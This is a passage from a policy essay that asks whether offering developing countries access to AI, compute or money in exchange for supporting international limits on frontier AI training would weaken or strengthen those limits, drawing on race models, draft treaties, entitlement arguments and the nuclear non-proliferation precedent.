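Ho and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. If a neutral coalition had powerful AI, falling behind would be less of a disaster for either side in a race, so both might feel able to slow down. Martinet and colleagues also want the partners to compete on reliability and public trust instead of trying to match every frontier benchmark. Governments would own the project, so they could write a ceiling into its charter before the first training run. Adding one later would require them to make their own investment less valuable. Without a ceiling in the charter,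 I expect this design would loosen limits more often than it tightened them.

### Public compute

In July 2026, civil society groups asked for a network of AI research centres with a central hub, open to researchers from developing countries. Lean reports the groups' complaint that a few corporations control the world's compute and that even open models often depend on proprietary hosting services. The groups want "common but differentiated responsibilities" for AI, a principle from climate negotiations under which all countries have duties but richer countries have heavier ones.

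Regional versions would serve a similar purpose on a smaller scale. The European Union plans a Resource for AI Science in Europe, which CFG's *RAISE the bar* says could be the research hub of a "CERN for AI". Stauffacher's proposal that neighbouring countries pool their computing facilities would give the Global South a regional version too.

Public compute is the easiest of the three designs to combine with a limit, because users never take possession of the chips and the operator can see how large each job is. Hausenloy and colleagues note that commercial cloud providers already track the size of training runs in their ordinary business, so a public operator could do the same and refuse any job above the limit. MAGIC itself might include a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely under monitoring. How much a user could train would depend on the size of the cluster and how strictly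 the operator counted repeated jobs toward the limit.

The civil society groups did not offer to support catastrophic-risk limits in return. The moratorium they want covers uses that threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. A frontier state could still propose an exchange, for example by paying for centres only in countries that accept the limits. But countries short of engineers and reliable internet connections might not be very grateful for computing time alone.

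### Open research under a common ceiling

In July 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that gives away far more knowledge than any of these laboratories would, while also imposing a strict limit. The United States and China make a verified deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Meanwhile, developers make their research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction that governments will follow it.

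A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, explains how this would work. Companies would do all training and experiments in special research data centres, monitored by American and Chinese auditors. Other data centres would only run approved models for customers. Almost all code, methods and experimental results from the research centres would be public, but the model weights and much of the training data would not leave them. Anyone could buy computing time in the research centres and get the same access as a frontier company's own researchers.

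Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that broad diffusion follows from two other principles: no sudden leaps in capability, and open research. If the leaders have to go slowly and publish what they learn, others will catch up. In the scenario, companies in several countries reach the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s, and all pause there.

Openness should also help enforce the ceiling. A company has less reason to look for a risky breakthrough if its competitors will see it at once, and an illegal training run is harder to hide from the whole public than from a few overworked auditors. *Total research transparency would be nice* similarly argues that openness would simplify setting and enforcing the rules. Openness removes only part of the incentive to race, though, because a company could still gain an advantage from better training data, much of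 which stays private.

The authors reconcile sharing with a limit by publishing knowledge while guarding weights and machines. Published methods are safe only if outsiders cannot get enough compute to use them. Rodriguez and Cox report the authors' estimate that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. The authors also guess, very roughly, that 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak under full openness, compared with 14 per cent under the strictest secrecy. They accept the higher figure because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Their main safeguard is to stop researchers from developing dangerous algorithms. If that failed, anyone could learn from the public record how to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

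The weights need protection as well. One layer of defence is a cap of about one megabyte per second on all data leaving a research centre. At that rate, sending out a terabyte of weights would occupy the entire channel for nearly twelve days. Because the plan requires a public copy of all outgoing data, a thief might hide the weights in one per cent of the traffic, but that would take more than three years. The cap protects smaller models less, since their weights take less time to send.

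The world would keep making chips during a ten-year delay, so if the deal then broke down, developers could race with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute as before. Kokotajlo therefore wants the parties to be able to destroy data centres built after the deal. If this applied to sites in other countries, Kenya could lose a new data centre because of a dispute between the United States and China.

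The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent, and expect leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the openness. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible but includes no procedure for making decisions. Someone would have to decide when to raise the ceiling, and dozens of companies waiting just below it would have a stake in the decision.

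Most developing states would have no formal part in that decision. The deal would begin with the United States and China and expand to countries with major AI programmes or a place in the chip supply chain. A country with neither would receive the published research whether or not it supported the ceiling, so offering the research could not win its support. The plan could work without that support, except where the country could host a secret project. The main safeguard against secret projects is monitoring the chips.

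## The case that promised access loosens the limits

Most of these plans treat the limit and the access as separate parts of a deal, in which governments first agree on a limit and then share AI that falls below it. The case against access bargains is that a promise to share would itself push the limit up or make it harder to enforce. This could happen in at least five ways, and a bargain that avoids one may still run into another.

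### A right to whatever nobody has forbidden

If a treaty gave its members a right to "peaceful" AI, modelled on Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, its negotiators would have to say which AI is not peaceful. Uppsala University peace researcher Hatz and a co-author point out that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. Negotiators would probably list the dangerous capabilities they could foresee, and frontier states would have promised to share everything else, including any dangerous capabilities the list missed.

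Promised access would make it harder to restrict a model that turns out to have a dangerous capability nobody foresaw. Suppose several countries build their vaccine programmes around an American biology model, and two years later testers find that it also helps people make viruses more contagious. The US government could restrict the model on its own if there were no treaty, but under the treaty American diplomats would have to persuade the other members that something they were owed is now too dangerous for them to have, and some members would suspect a commercial motive.

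Better drafting could prevent much of this. Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue unless an evaluation finds a capability that the parties have already agreed to treat as a trigger. A treaty could promise access on the same terms, so that a member would lose its claim to any system that reached a trigger. But the parties would still have to think of the triggers in advance, and Hatz and her co-author admit that verifying the safety of advanced AI is very difficult. Promising named services, such as a particular medical model for a fixed number of years, would be safer because it gives members no claim to anything else.

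### Helping followers catch up

Shared technology can also narrow the gap between the leader and its followers, and a state that had no hope of winning a race might then enter it. Dennis and colleagues raise this worry about benefit sharing. They rely on a formal model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which works as follows:

1. Two states compete to be first to deploy a powerful technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In the case that matters here, the leader is at 2 and the laggard at 1.
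2. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more advanced than its knowledge allows. A more advanced version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster.
3. At the end of each period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.
4. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*. If either state causes a disaster, both get −1. The number *e*, which lies between 0 and 1, is their "enmity", or how much each would mind the other winning.

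Knowledge makes deployment safer in this model. In one of its numerical examples, a state that deploys the most advanced version it can has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time. If it holds back by one level, the chance is 1 per cent. A laggard at level 1 has no less advanced version to deploy, so every deployment carries the 11 per cent risk. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy a version as powerful as its old one at a risk of 1 per cent.

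Whether catching up is good or bad therefore depends on what the laggard would have done while it was behind. That depends on enmity multiplied by how effective the laggard's basic technology is. Stafford and colleagues find three cases, under certain conditions on the other numbers:

- **Low enmity or very weak technology.** Both states wait until they have mastered the technology. There is no risk of disaster, and catching up changes nothing.
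- **A middle range.** The laggard waits while it is behind. If it catches up, both states deploy cautious versions, and the risk rises.
- **High enmity and fairly effective technology.** The laggard gambles while it is behind. If it catches up, it can compete more safely, and the risk falls.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* implies that sharing is safest with a capable and hostile rival and can be dangerous with a weaker or friendlier one. An access bargain would mainly involve sharing with the second kind, since most developing states are far behind the leader and few are its bitter enemies. Stafford and colleagues also suspect that more competitors would mean more risk.

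Even sharing safety research can backfire in this model. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states hold back when deploying their best version carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent, but always deploy it when the risk is below about 17 per cent. A donor that shared a method for cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

However, the model only compares a race before and after the laggard catches up. It does not include a decision to share, and Stafford and colleagues caution against using it as a general guide to whom to help. It also assumes that both states are competing for a decisive military or political advantage, and cheap use of a chatbot does not bring a health ministry closer to one. The worry applies mainly to sharing compute and training methods with recipients that have the engineers to use them, such as India.

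*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), by two of the same researchers, does model sharing itself and reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research of its own. The gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to reach the most powerful technology first, while the laggard gets a growing supply of tested technology without paying for research. There are also fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

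This is a good answer to the claim that sharing must narrow the gap, but it applies poorly to developing states. In one example, the deal works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, it poses little threat, so the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Under other assumptions, the leader will share with a distant laggard, but only to avoid damage from the laggard's accidents. The United States may therefore have a selfish reason to make such a deal with China but not with Kenya.

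### Leaving with the goods

O'Keefe feared that a member would leave and keep its chips or weights. Whether it would leave depends on how much of the bargain's benefit it could keep. In the earlier example, one state has an outside option of 5. The bargain raises the value of its access to 10, and complying with the limit reduces that to 8. If the state would lose everything the bargain added by leaving, it would get 5, so it stays.

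Now suppose the state can keep a share *r* of the added 5 after it leaves. Leaving then gives it 5 + 5*r*, which is more than 8 if *r* is above 0.6. A government that could keep two-thirds of what it had received would therefore gain by leaving, and the other members would have helped to equip a state that no longer admits inspectors.

The obvious remedy is to offer benefits that stop when a member leaves, such as the use of a model on the provider's own machines. Chips, as Belfield points out, quickly become outdated, which offers some protection, but less than it seems to. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a stock of chips that could do only one twenty-seventh of a dangerous training run today could do the whole run three years from now. The chips would have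 little market value by then, but they would be more dangerous than when they arrived. Built-in hardware controls might help, though Dennis and colleagues think they need much more research.

### Sellers and customers who want a higher line

Companies that sell chips or models would want a promise of access to cover as many of their products as possible. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule that capped exports of AI chips to many countries. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* reports that critics, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected that the rule kept American companies out of important markets. That May, while the Trump administration was designing a replacement, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, wrote that American companies would lose major foreign markets under very tight controls, which could also endanger the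 country's lead in AI. It added that lifting most controls outside China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue.

The chip industry opposed these caps even when no treaty had promised chips to anyone. A treaty would give the industry a better argument, because looser caps would help the government keep that promise. Recipient countries would often side with the industry. A country that had built data centres and trained engineers to use one generation of chips would want the next generation too, and its diplomats could ask for it at every review of the treaty.

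This evidence is weak, because the dispute was about exports, not catastrophic-risk limits. Commercial interests could also help protect the limits. A company with a licence to sell approved models in sixty countries would lose a great deal if the agreement collapsed, and it would want inspectors to catch competitors who cheated. A company's stake in the limits depends largely on what it sells. A ceiling on frontier training makes little difference to the maker of an app that identifies crop diseases, but it could cost a chip company some of its largest orders.

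### Suppliers who compete on easy terms

O'Keefe expects an American offer to compete with Chinese technology that comes on looser terms. Suppose the United States and China each offer a country access that it values at 10, on condition that it accepts inspections that lower the offer's value by 2. If China drops the inspections, its offer is worth 10 and the American one only 8. The United States can match it by dropping its own inspections. The country then gets access without inspections, although both suppliers would have preferred to keep them.

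The United States and China are already competing for this kind of influence. Dennis and colleagues note that "shared benefits" is one of the three fundamental principles of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and that the US government pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries. The Carnegie Endowment recommended using chips as leverage to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". Such states can use an offer from one supplier to get better terms from the other, so they are the least likely to accept strict terms.

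Suppliers could prevent this by agreeing on common terms. Stafford and Trager cite research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that most major nuclear suppliers began to require buyers to belong to non-proliferation agreements after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. If an AI agreement started with the United States and China, they could settle the conditions before either made an offer. This would be harder for a coalition of American allies, because China could remain outside as a rival supplier.

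### What a tighter line costs a member

Members may also resist tightening a limit after they have joined. The condition for joining, p(B − A) > C − S, shows why. The state in the earlier example, with A = 5, B = 10 and C − S = 2, joined because it put p, the chance that the promise will be kept, above 0.4.

Then researchers discover that systems just below the line are dangerous, and the other parties propose to lower it. This would remove the best systems from the package and reduce the value of the promised access to 6. The state would gain at most 1 from the bargain and still give up 2, so no value of p would make membership worthwhile. Even if delivery were certain, membership would leave the state 1 worse off than staying out, whereas before it left the state 3 better off. The state therefore has good reason to oppose the change, or to leave if the others go ahead.

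More generally, if B(L) is the value of the access promised when the line is at L, the state wants to be a member only while

B(L) > A + (C − S)/p

If the state is certain that the promise will be kept, access has to stay above 7. If it puts the probability at 0.8, access has to stay above 7.5. The less a member trusts the promise, the less the other parties can tighten the limit.

The example assumes that A stays at 5, but A would fall if every supplier obeyed the tighter limit, because countries outside the agreement would lose the best systems too. With A at 3, the state would still want to be a member if p was above about 0.67. A government might also support the tighter limit because it would make the whole world safer. With delivery certain, it should vote for the tighter limit if it values that safety at more than the 4 it loses in access. But it could then do better by leaving while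 the others kept the limit.

Frontier states can avoid this problem by offering something that keeps its value when the line moves. In the table, the bargain always adds 5 to what the state had before, and lowering the line destroys four-fifths of whatever part of that total is frontier AI.

| What the added 5 consists of | Value after the line is lowered | p needed to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI only | 1 | No value is high enough |
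| Half frontier AI, half money | 3 | Above 0.67 |
| Money, or goods unaffected by the line | 5 | Above 0.4, as before |

Suitable goods could include internet connections, electricity supply and single-purpose AI applications, such as farming advice tools. Dennis and colleagues consider digital infrastructure and single-purpose applications comparatively low-risk and think frontier states could start funding them immediately.

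The payments should not depend on how well the AI industry does. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pass the dividends to other countries. If a stricter limit cut the companies' profits, it would also cut these payments, giving recipients a reason to oppose it. A fixed annual sum from a government budget would not create this conflict.

Governments may not keep paying, though. Stafford and Trager found that a deal to pay the laggard in money can fail where a deal to share technology would work. With money, the gap keeps growing, and once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer needs to pay the laggard to stay out of the race. The laggard expects this and starts racing earlier, so the leader has less reason to make the first payment. Most developing states could not race anyway, so frontier states would be paying them for votes, inspections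 and the use of territory, which remain useful however large the gap becomes. But the record on aid is poor. According to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. Paying in money protects B but may lower p.

### A halt that promises very little

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, treats benefits as secondary to the limit. Under its halt, people could still use current AI, and developers could still build systems for particular tasks, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the AI research that the agreement would restrict, so governments could check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

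The halt could last for decades. It might end, for example, once researchers have had years of success solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and other states with significant power or influence over AI development could be admitted later. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then take stronger measures.

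This design avoids most of the problems above. Nobody has a right to new kinds of AI, and no member receives help towards building frontier systems. The two largest potential suppliers are on the same side. Members can lower the ceiling on new training without taking away the models that people already use, so a recipient loses much less from a tighter limit. A member could still leave and keep the chips on its territory. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry, so companies would still have reason to lobby against it.

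*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies similar limits but has different institutions. It also has rules that favour a tighter limit:

- If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the treaty's agency could change the training ceiling at once. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it.
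- The council could approve a permanent change by a simple majority, but it would need two-thirds to exempt a safe activity such as medical technology from the ceiling.
- The treaty would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence.

The benefit to a developing state is harder to see. Protection from a catastrophe gives it little reason to join, because it can free-ride on the members. As a member it could keep using today's AI, but it can already do that. Scher and colleagues do not say how much AI infrastructure a country might receive as an inducement or who would pay for it. Their draft does more to lower A in the inequality, by denying chips to non-members, than to raise B.

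A halt may also appeal to some governments because it would stop the United States and China from building more capable systems while other countries are still learning to use the current ones. A government worried about losing call-centre and outsourced software jobs might welcome the delay. Another might object that a halt would lock in the present international order and postpone new medicines that its people need.

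The treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives smaller states more say. Every member has a vote in a conference that sets overall policy and the budget. The executive council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members from different regions. Eight votes make a majority, so the elected members could outvote the permanent ones if they voted together. That would be risky if the treaty promised them frontier AI, because they would have both a reason to loosen the limit and the votes to do it. The treaty makes no such promise, so they would gain much less from a higher limit, though a country that wanted to train its own models would still gain something.

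The same treaty would allow members to fund training and beneficial uses of safe AI in other countries, but only through voluntary contributions. Its regular budget would come from compulsory dues, on a scale based on the UN's. Moving the development money into that budget would give poorer members a more dependable benefit, paid for mostly by richer ones, and its value would not depend on where the limits are set. A modest sum might be enough for a country like Malawi, which gives up almost nothing under the halt, but India would probably want far more because it would be giving up the chance to build its own frontier models.

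## Two cases against trading access: it is owed, or it will spread anyway

Asking what Malawi or India would want in return for its support assumes that frontier states should trade access to AI for it. Some critics think frontier states owe developing states access and so have no right to attach conditions. Others think AI will spread anyway, so developing states don't need a deal to get it. Scholefield and colleagues list benefit sharing among the incentives for signing a treaty, but even they acknowledge that it matters for other reasons too.

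### The argument that access is owed

The argument against selling access goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build AI partly from the data, labour and resources of people all over the world.
2. AI puts everyone at risk, including people who had no say in building it.
3. People who contribute to a technology, or bear its risks, have a claim to some of its benefits.
4. Nobody who controls something that others need and have a claim to should charge political support for it.
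5. Frontier states should therefore not make access depend on support for their limits.

The two civil society networks that asked for public compute, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, make the point about labour and resources most forcefully. Their *Joint statement* (2026) describes poorly paid work on training data, and the minerals, land, energy and water that poorer countries supply to an industry they do not control. According to the statement, American and Chinese companies have over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are uneasy about both words in "benefit-sharing". They think "sharing" may mirror a relationship of dependence, and that calling the profits "benefits" seems to deny that the profits come from extraction.

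In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their five arguments is that inventors draw on knowledge humanity has accumulated over millennia, and should give something back. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who merely happen to benefit from a public good do not have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, so they do more than happen to benefit.

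It is harder to show that a fisherman on a remote island contributed anything to a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the practical course is to ensure everyone gets something. But a contribution does not determine what form the repayment should take. An underpaid data worker in Nairobi has a claim to better wages from her employer, and giving chips to Kenya's government does not meet it.

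The argument from risk does cover everyone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) briefly mentions that if all people share some of the risk from AI, they should share the benefits too. But this argument has an odd consequence for an access bargain. A limit that works would reduce the compensation frontier states owe for imposing the risk, because it makes everyone safer, while a frontier state that refuses any limit would owe the most.

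The argument that access is owed depends on people needing AI, and that is its weakest step for now. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary for securing anyone's human rights, though they may become so. They describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. If the Chamberlens had offered the forceps to any town whose council backed the family in a political dispute, most people would find that worse than charging a fee, because women in labour would suffer for their council's decision. Few would object if the family had taught only surgeons who agreed to learn to use the forceps safely.

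An access bargain can include conditions on how recipients use what they are given, such as requiring a data centre to admit inspectors, and conditions unrelated to that use, such as asking for a vote in the UN General Assembly. The entitlement argument is much stronger against the second kind. It is strongest where the people who lose out had no part in the decision, as when farmers lose an advice tool because their government did not sign.

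The argument also allows some trade. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that everyone should get "something significant", but that inventors may deserve more than others. Frontier states could therefore give every country the access they owe it and bargain with any access beyond that. But nobody has worked out how much they owe, so a developing state could plausibly say that it was already owed whatever they offered.

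### When an offer becomes coercive

Dennis and colleagues describe how benefit sharing could turn into coercion. A frontier state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. The chip embargo in the earlier example works this way, since it pushed a state into joining and left it with 8, down from 9 before the embargo.

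Coercion can also develop slowly out of a fair offer. A country builds its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign model and lets its alternatives lapse, and the supplier then threatens to withdraw the model unless the country adopts some policy. Suppose years of dependence cut the outside option to 3 for the state that had an outside option of 5 and got 8 by joining. The supplier can then add demands that take away up to 5 of the 8 before the state would do better to leave. The state could end up with barely more than 3, although it would have had 5 if it had never joined.

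Suppliers sometimes withdraw access suddenly. In 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using two frontier AI systems that universities and companies abroad already relied on, and restored access at the end of June, according to the *Express Tribune*. A health ministry choosing a supplier would have to allow for the chance of another, longer ban.

ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper addressed to the G7, proposes binding access rights and continuity clauses to protect users from such disruptions. A continuity clause might require a supplier to give two years' notice before ending a service. It would need an exception for models that turn out to be dangerous. Because a supplier could abuse that exception, someone else would have to decide when it applied.

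Monitoring causes a similar problem. Dennis and colleagues point out that if shared chips have built-in monitoring, recipients get the technology only by accepting outside control, which defeats the purpose for governments that wanted more independence. The parties could require every member's consent before anyone switches off chips remotely, but then a state that broke the limit could veto its own punishment. Requiring a large majority in a vote that excludes both the supplier and the accused state would be fairer to both.

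Wiaterek and Snoeij look to bargaining power to protect developing states. In April 2025 they described India as the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market, which might let it demand access on its own terms and negotiate for other countries. Access would still be traded, though on more equal terms, and countries with small markets would depend on India's willingness to negotiate for them.

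### Whether a common limit is a favour to the seller

Defenders of access bargains have a good reply to the charge of coercion. A limit on catastrophic AI protects the country receiving access as well as the one offering it, so supporting the limit is not a favour to the provider. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use its AI gains strategically, describes agreements that help every state that signs. O'Keefe, too, presented benefits as compensation for the burdens of regulation, not as a reward for obedience.

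Whether the reply works depends partly on how much a country values the protection. In the earlier ten-state example, each state gives up 3 by keeping the limit and provides safety worth 1 to every state, so each ends up with 7. Suppose one poor state values safety only a fifth as much, because hunger and disease are more urgent for its people. The same agreement gives it safety worth 2 in return for the 3 it gives up, a net loss of 1. The limit protects this state too, but it would be better off with no agreement, so its support is a favour to the others. Paying it 1 or more would be fair compensation, while getting its signature by threatening its existing access would leave it to bear the loss.

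The reply also depends on whom the limit binds. The United States and China would give up more than anyone else under a ban on building, so it is hard to accuse them of promoting it for their own advantage. If the limit covered only release, developing states would be helping to protect those two countries' lead as well as to prevent a catastrophe.

The conditions for lifting a restriction can show whether it is a safety measure or a bargaining tactic. If inspections would make it safe to sell a country chips, a supplier can reasonably withhold them until the country admits inspectors. But a UN vote does not make the chips safer, so a supplier that would lift the restriction in return for one either did not think the chips were dangerous or was willing to sell them anyway.

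### Treating safety as part of the share

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues take a position between entitlement and trade in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025). They define benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety" and combine three policies: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building the capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

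In a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country accepts non-proliferation in exchange for technology. Under Adan and colleagues' definition, non-proliferation is instead one of the terms on which everyone shares the technology. A country can claim its share because that is fair, so the share need not depend on how the country votes. Whether the share can include a particular system depends on how dangerous that system is.

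Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) gives practical examples from a workshop. India could extend the approach behind its public payments system to AI by using its national supercomputers to provide computing credits, host models in many languages and train officials from partner countries. Companies could pool patents or charge poorer countries less for licences, as some drug companies have done. Developing countries would also lead a review of AI's harms and benefits once it is in use.

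The plan includes a commitment to open-weight models, which can conflict with non-proliferation because nobody can recall published weights. The conflict is small for the modest, efficient models that the workshop favoured, such as Nigeria's multilingual N-ATLAS, but it would be serious for a model near the threshold for catastrophic risk.

If only frontier states decide which capabilities are dangerous, they could include any that are commercially valuable. An earlier paper led by Adan, *Voice and Access in AI* (2024), therefore pairs safety assurance with a bigger role for developing countries in governance. The South Centre, in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asks for a substantive part in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. A country that helped design a test is less likely to dismiss the result as protectionism, though it may also press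 for an easier test.

This middle position gives up most of the leverage that O'Keefe wanted. If a country receives its share whether or not it supports the limit, it can benefit from the limit without supporting it. Frontier states could still withhold the few things that are unsafe without inspections, such as large clusters of chips. They would have to rely on persuasion with a country like Malawi, which wants none of those things, though its refusal would do little to weaken the limit.

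### Where entitlement puts the line

People can have a right to benefit from AI without having a right to every AI system. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept restrictions on knowledge that people could use to do harm, and suggest delivering the benefits through tools and services instead. A treaty could therefore ban a virus-design model everywhere, and people would still have a right to the vaccines that a safer system helps to discover. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject exclusive benefit, so their view fits a limit on building AI systems better than a limit on release that lets a few companies keep the strongest systems and all the profits.

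An entitlement to access could still be a reason to raise the ceiling. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, and each year of caution may delay something these people urgently need. The more their claims count, the harder it is to defend a ceiling far below the level at which anyone expects danger. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling low because nobody knows where the danger starts. If access is owed, they would have to justify that choice to people who have a right to the benefits, rather than just a desire for them.

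The civil society networks would set some of their red lines on how AI is used rather than on how capable it is. The Global South Alliance wants governments to define red lines for applications that are incompatible with human rights, democracy and the well-being of society, according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*. A ban on social scoring, for example, would cover a small program that runs on an office computer but would not stop a company from training an enormous model that nobody uses for social scoring. Frontier states that want support for a ceiling on capability might have to accept limits on surveillance in return, which would not involve transferring any AI.

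### The argument that AI will spread without a deal

Others think the trade is unnecessary because developing countries will get AI anyway. Dennis and colleagues reported that, by early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open models hundreds of millions of times and the price of using leading models was falling. Few people need to build their own model to benefit from AI.

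AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) explains why a supplier would struggle to stop AI from spreading. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, so states that control those materials can decide who is able to build one. AI has no equivalent material. Chips come closest, but there are reports of large-scale smuggling into China, and anyone can copy software indefinitely. If open models stay close behind the leading models, they will be good enough for most business and military uses, and governments will have less reason to bargain for restricted chips.

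The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, so Finke's estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months is a rough measure of how far open models trail the leading American ones. A seven-month delay hardly matters for translating a clinic's records or advising a farmer, but it matters more for finding flaws in software before attackers do. *The politics of inevitability* (theglobal.blog, 2026) points out that whether a government should seek a patron or build on open models depends on whether that gap lasts.

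A limit would change the gap between frontier and open models. Suppose the United States and China stop training models above a set capability limit but allow open releases of everything below it. At the current pace, open developers would reach the limit in about seven months, and frontier states would then have no exclusive models to offer. If the agreement also banned open weights near the limit, the best permitted models would be available only from companies that control access, so developing states would need a deal to get them. The argument that AI will spread anyway is therefore weakest under the kind of strict limit that an access bargain is meant to support.

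AI Frontiers' argument also applies better to finished models than to the largest training runs. Smugglers can move thousands of chips, but a frontier run needs a large data centre, which is much harder to hide. Governments may be unable to stop people from using today's open models but still able to prevent anyone from training far stronger ones. The lowest workable limit on use is therefore about the level of the best weights already published. That level rises with each new release, so a government that expects to want a low limit has a reason to negotiate early.

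### What does not spread by itself

A model that anyone can download is of little use to a village without electricity. The South Centre lists energy, connectivity, computing power, finance and digital skills as gaps that governments still have to close.

Cost is still an obstacle, though a smaller one than it was. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month of moderate use of a leading model, with a million words or word fragments in and a million out, cost about $18, or roughly 9 per cent of monthly income per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. A tenfold fall in price would cut these shares to about 0.9 and 1.7 per cent. However, AI agents that work on a task for hours use far more text than a person typing questions, so the bill for a useful service may not fall as fast as the price per word.

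Governments also have little money to fill the gaps themselves. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that high public debt rules out costly industrial policies for much of the developing world, but governments can still help businesses adopt AI. Companies are also slow to adapt models to languages whose speakers are poor, because the work is less profitable.

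Open weights solve the problem of revocable service for a country that can run them itself. A government with its own machines and engineers can keep using a downloaded model whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but one that rents foreign servers to run it can still lose access.

Because of these gaps, providing power supply, internet connections, training and adaptation to local languages would add more to what a country would have anyway than providing model subscriptions would.

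### Whether only frontier states' consent matters

Someone could accept all of this and still think a bargain with developing states is a distraction. Only a few countries can build catastrophic AI or make the chips for it, so an agreement among them would remove most of the danger. Plan A starts with a deal between the United States and China, and another article in AI Frontiers proposes that the two countries verify a slowdown by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Two governments can reach a deal much faster than 190, and they would not have to raise the limit to please anyone else.

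Capping training runs at 10^24 FLOP would require the cooperation of far more countries than capping them at 10^26, because more governments could afford to exceed the lower cap. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 1,000 of them can complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about a month. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, those chips cost around $31 million. Many middle-income governments could afford that, although engineers would be harder to find. A 10^26 FLOP run takes 100,000 chips for a month, and those chips cost about $3.1 billion.

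The number also grows over time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^24 in a little over four years. By then, a country with $31 million worth of today's chips could build what only a frontier company can build now. Restrictions on AI research might slow this down, but a secret programme could still use any methods that became public. The United States and China could start alone, but they would eventually need other countries to admit inspectors. They would probably get better terms by asking before those countries had a training programme to give up.

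## What the nuclear bargain bought and what it spread

When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the nuclear powers were asking other states to forgo nuclear weapons early, while most had no nuclear programme to give up. More than 50 countries signed on the first day alongside the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). About 190 states now belong. Their experience is the longest available test of how promising access to a peaceful technology affects a limit on its dangerous uses.

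### Who joined, and for what

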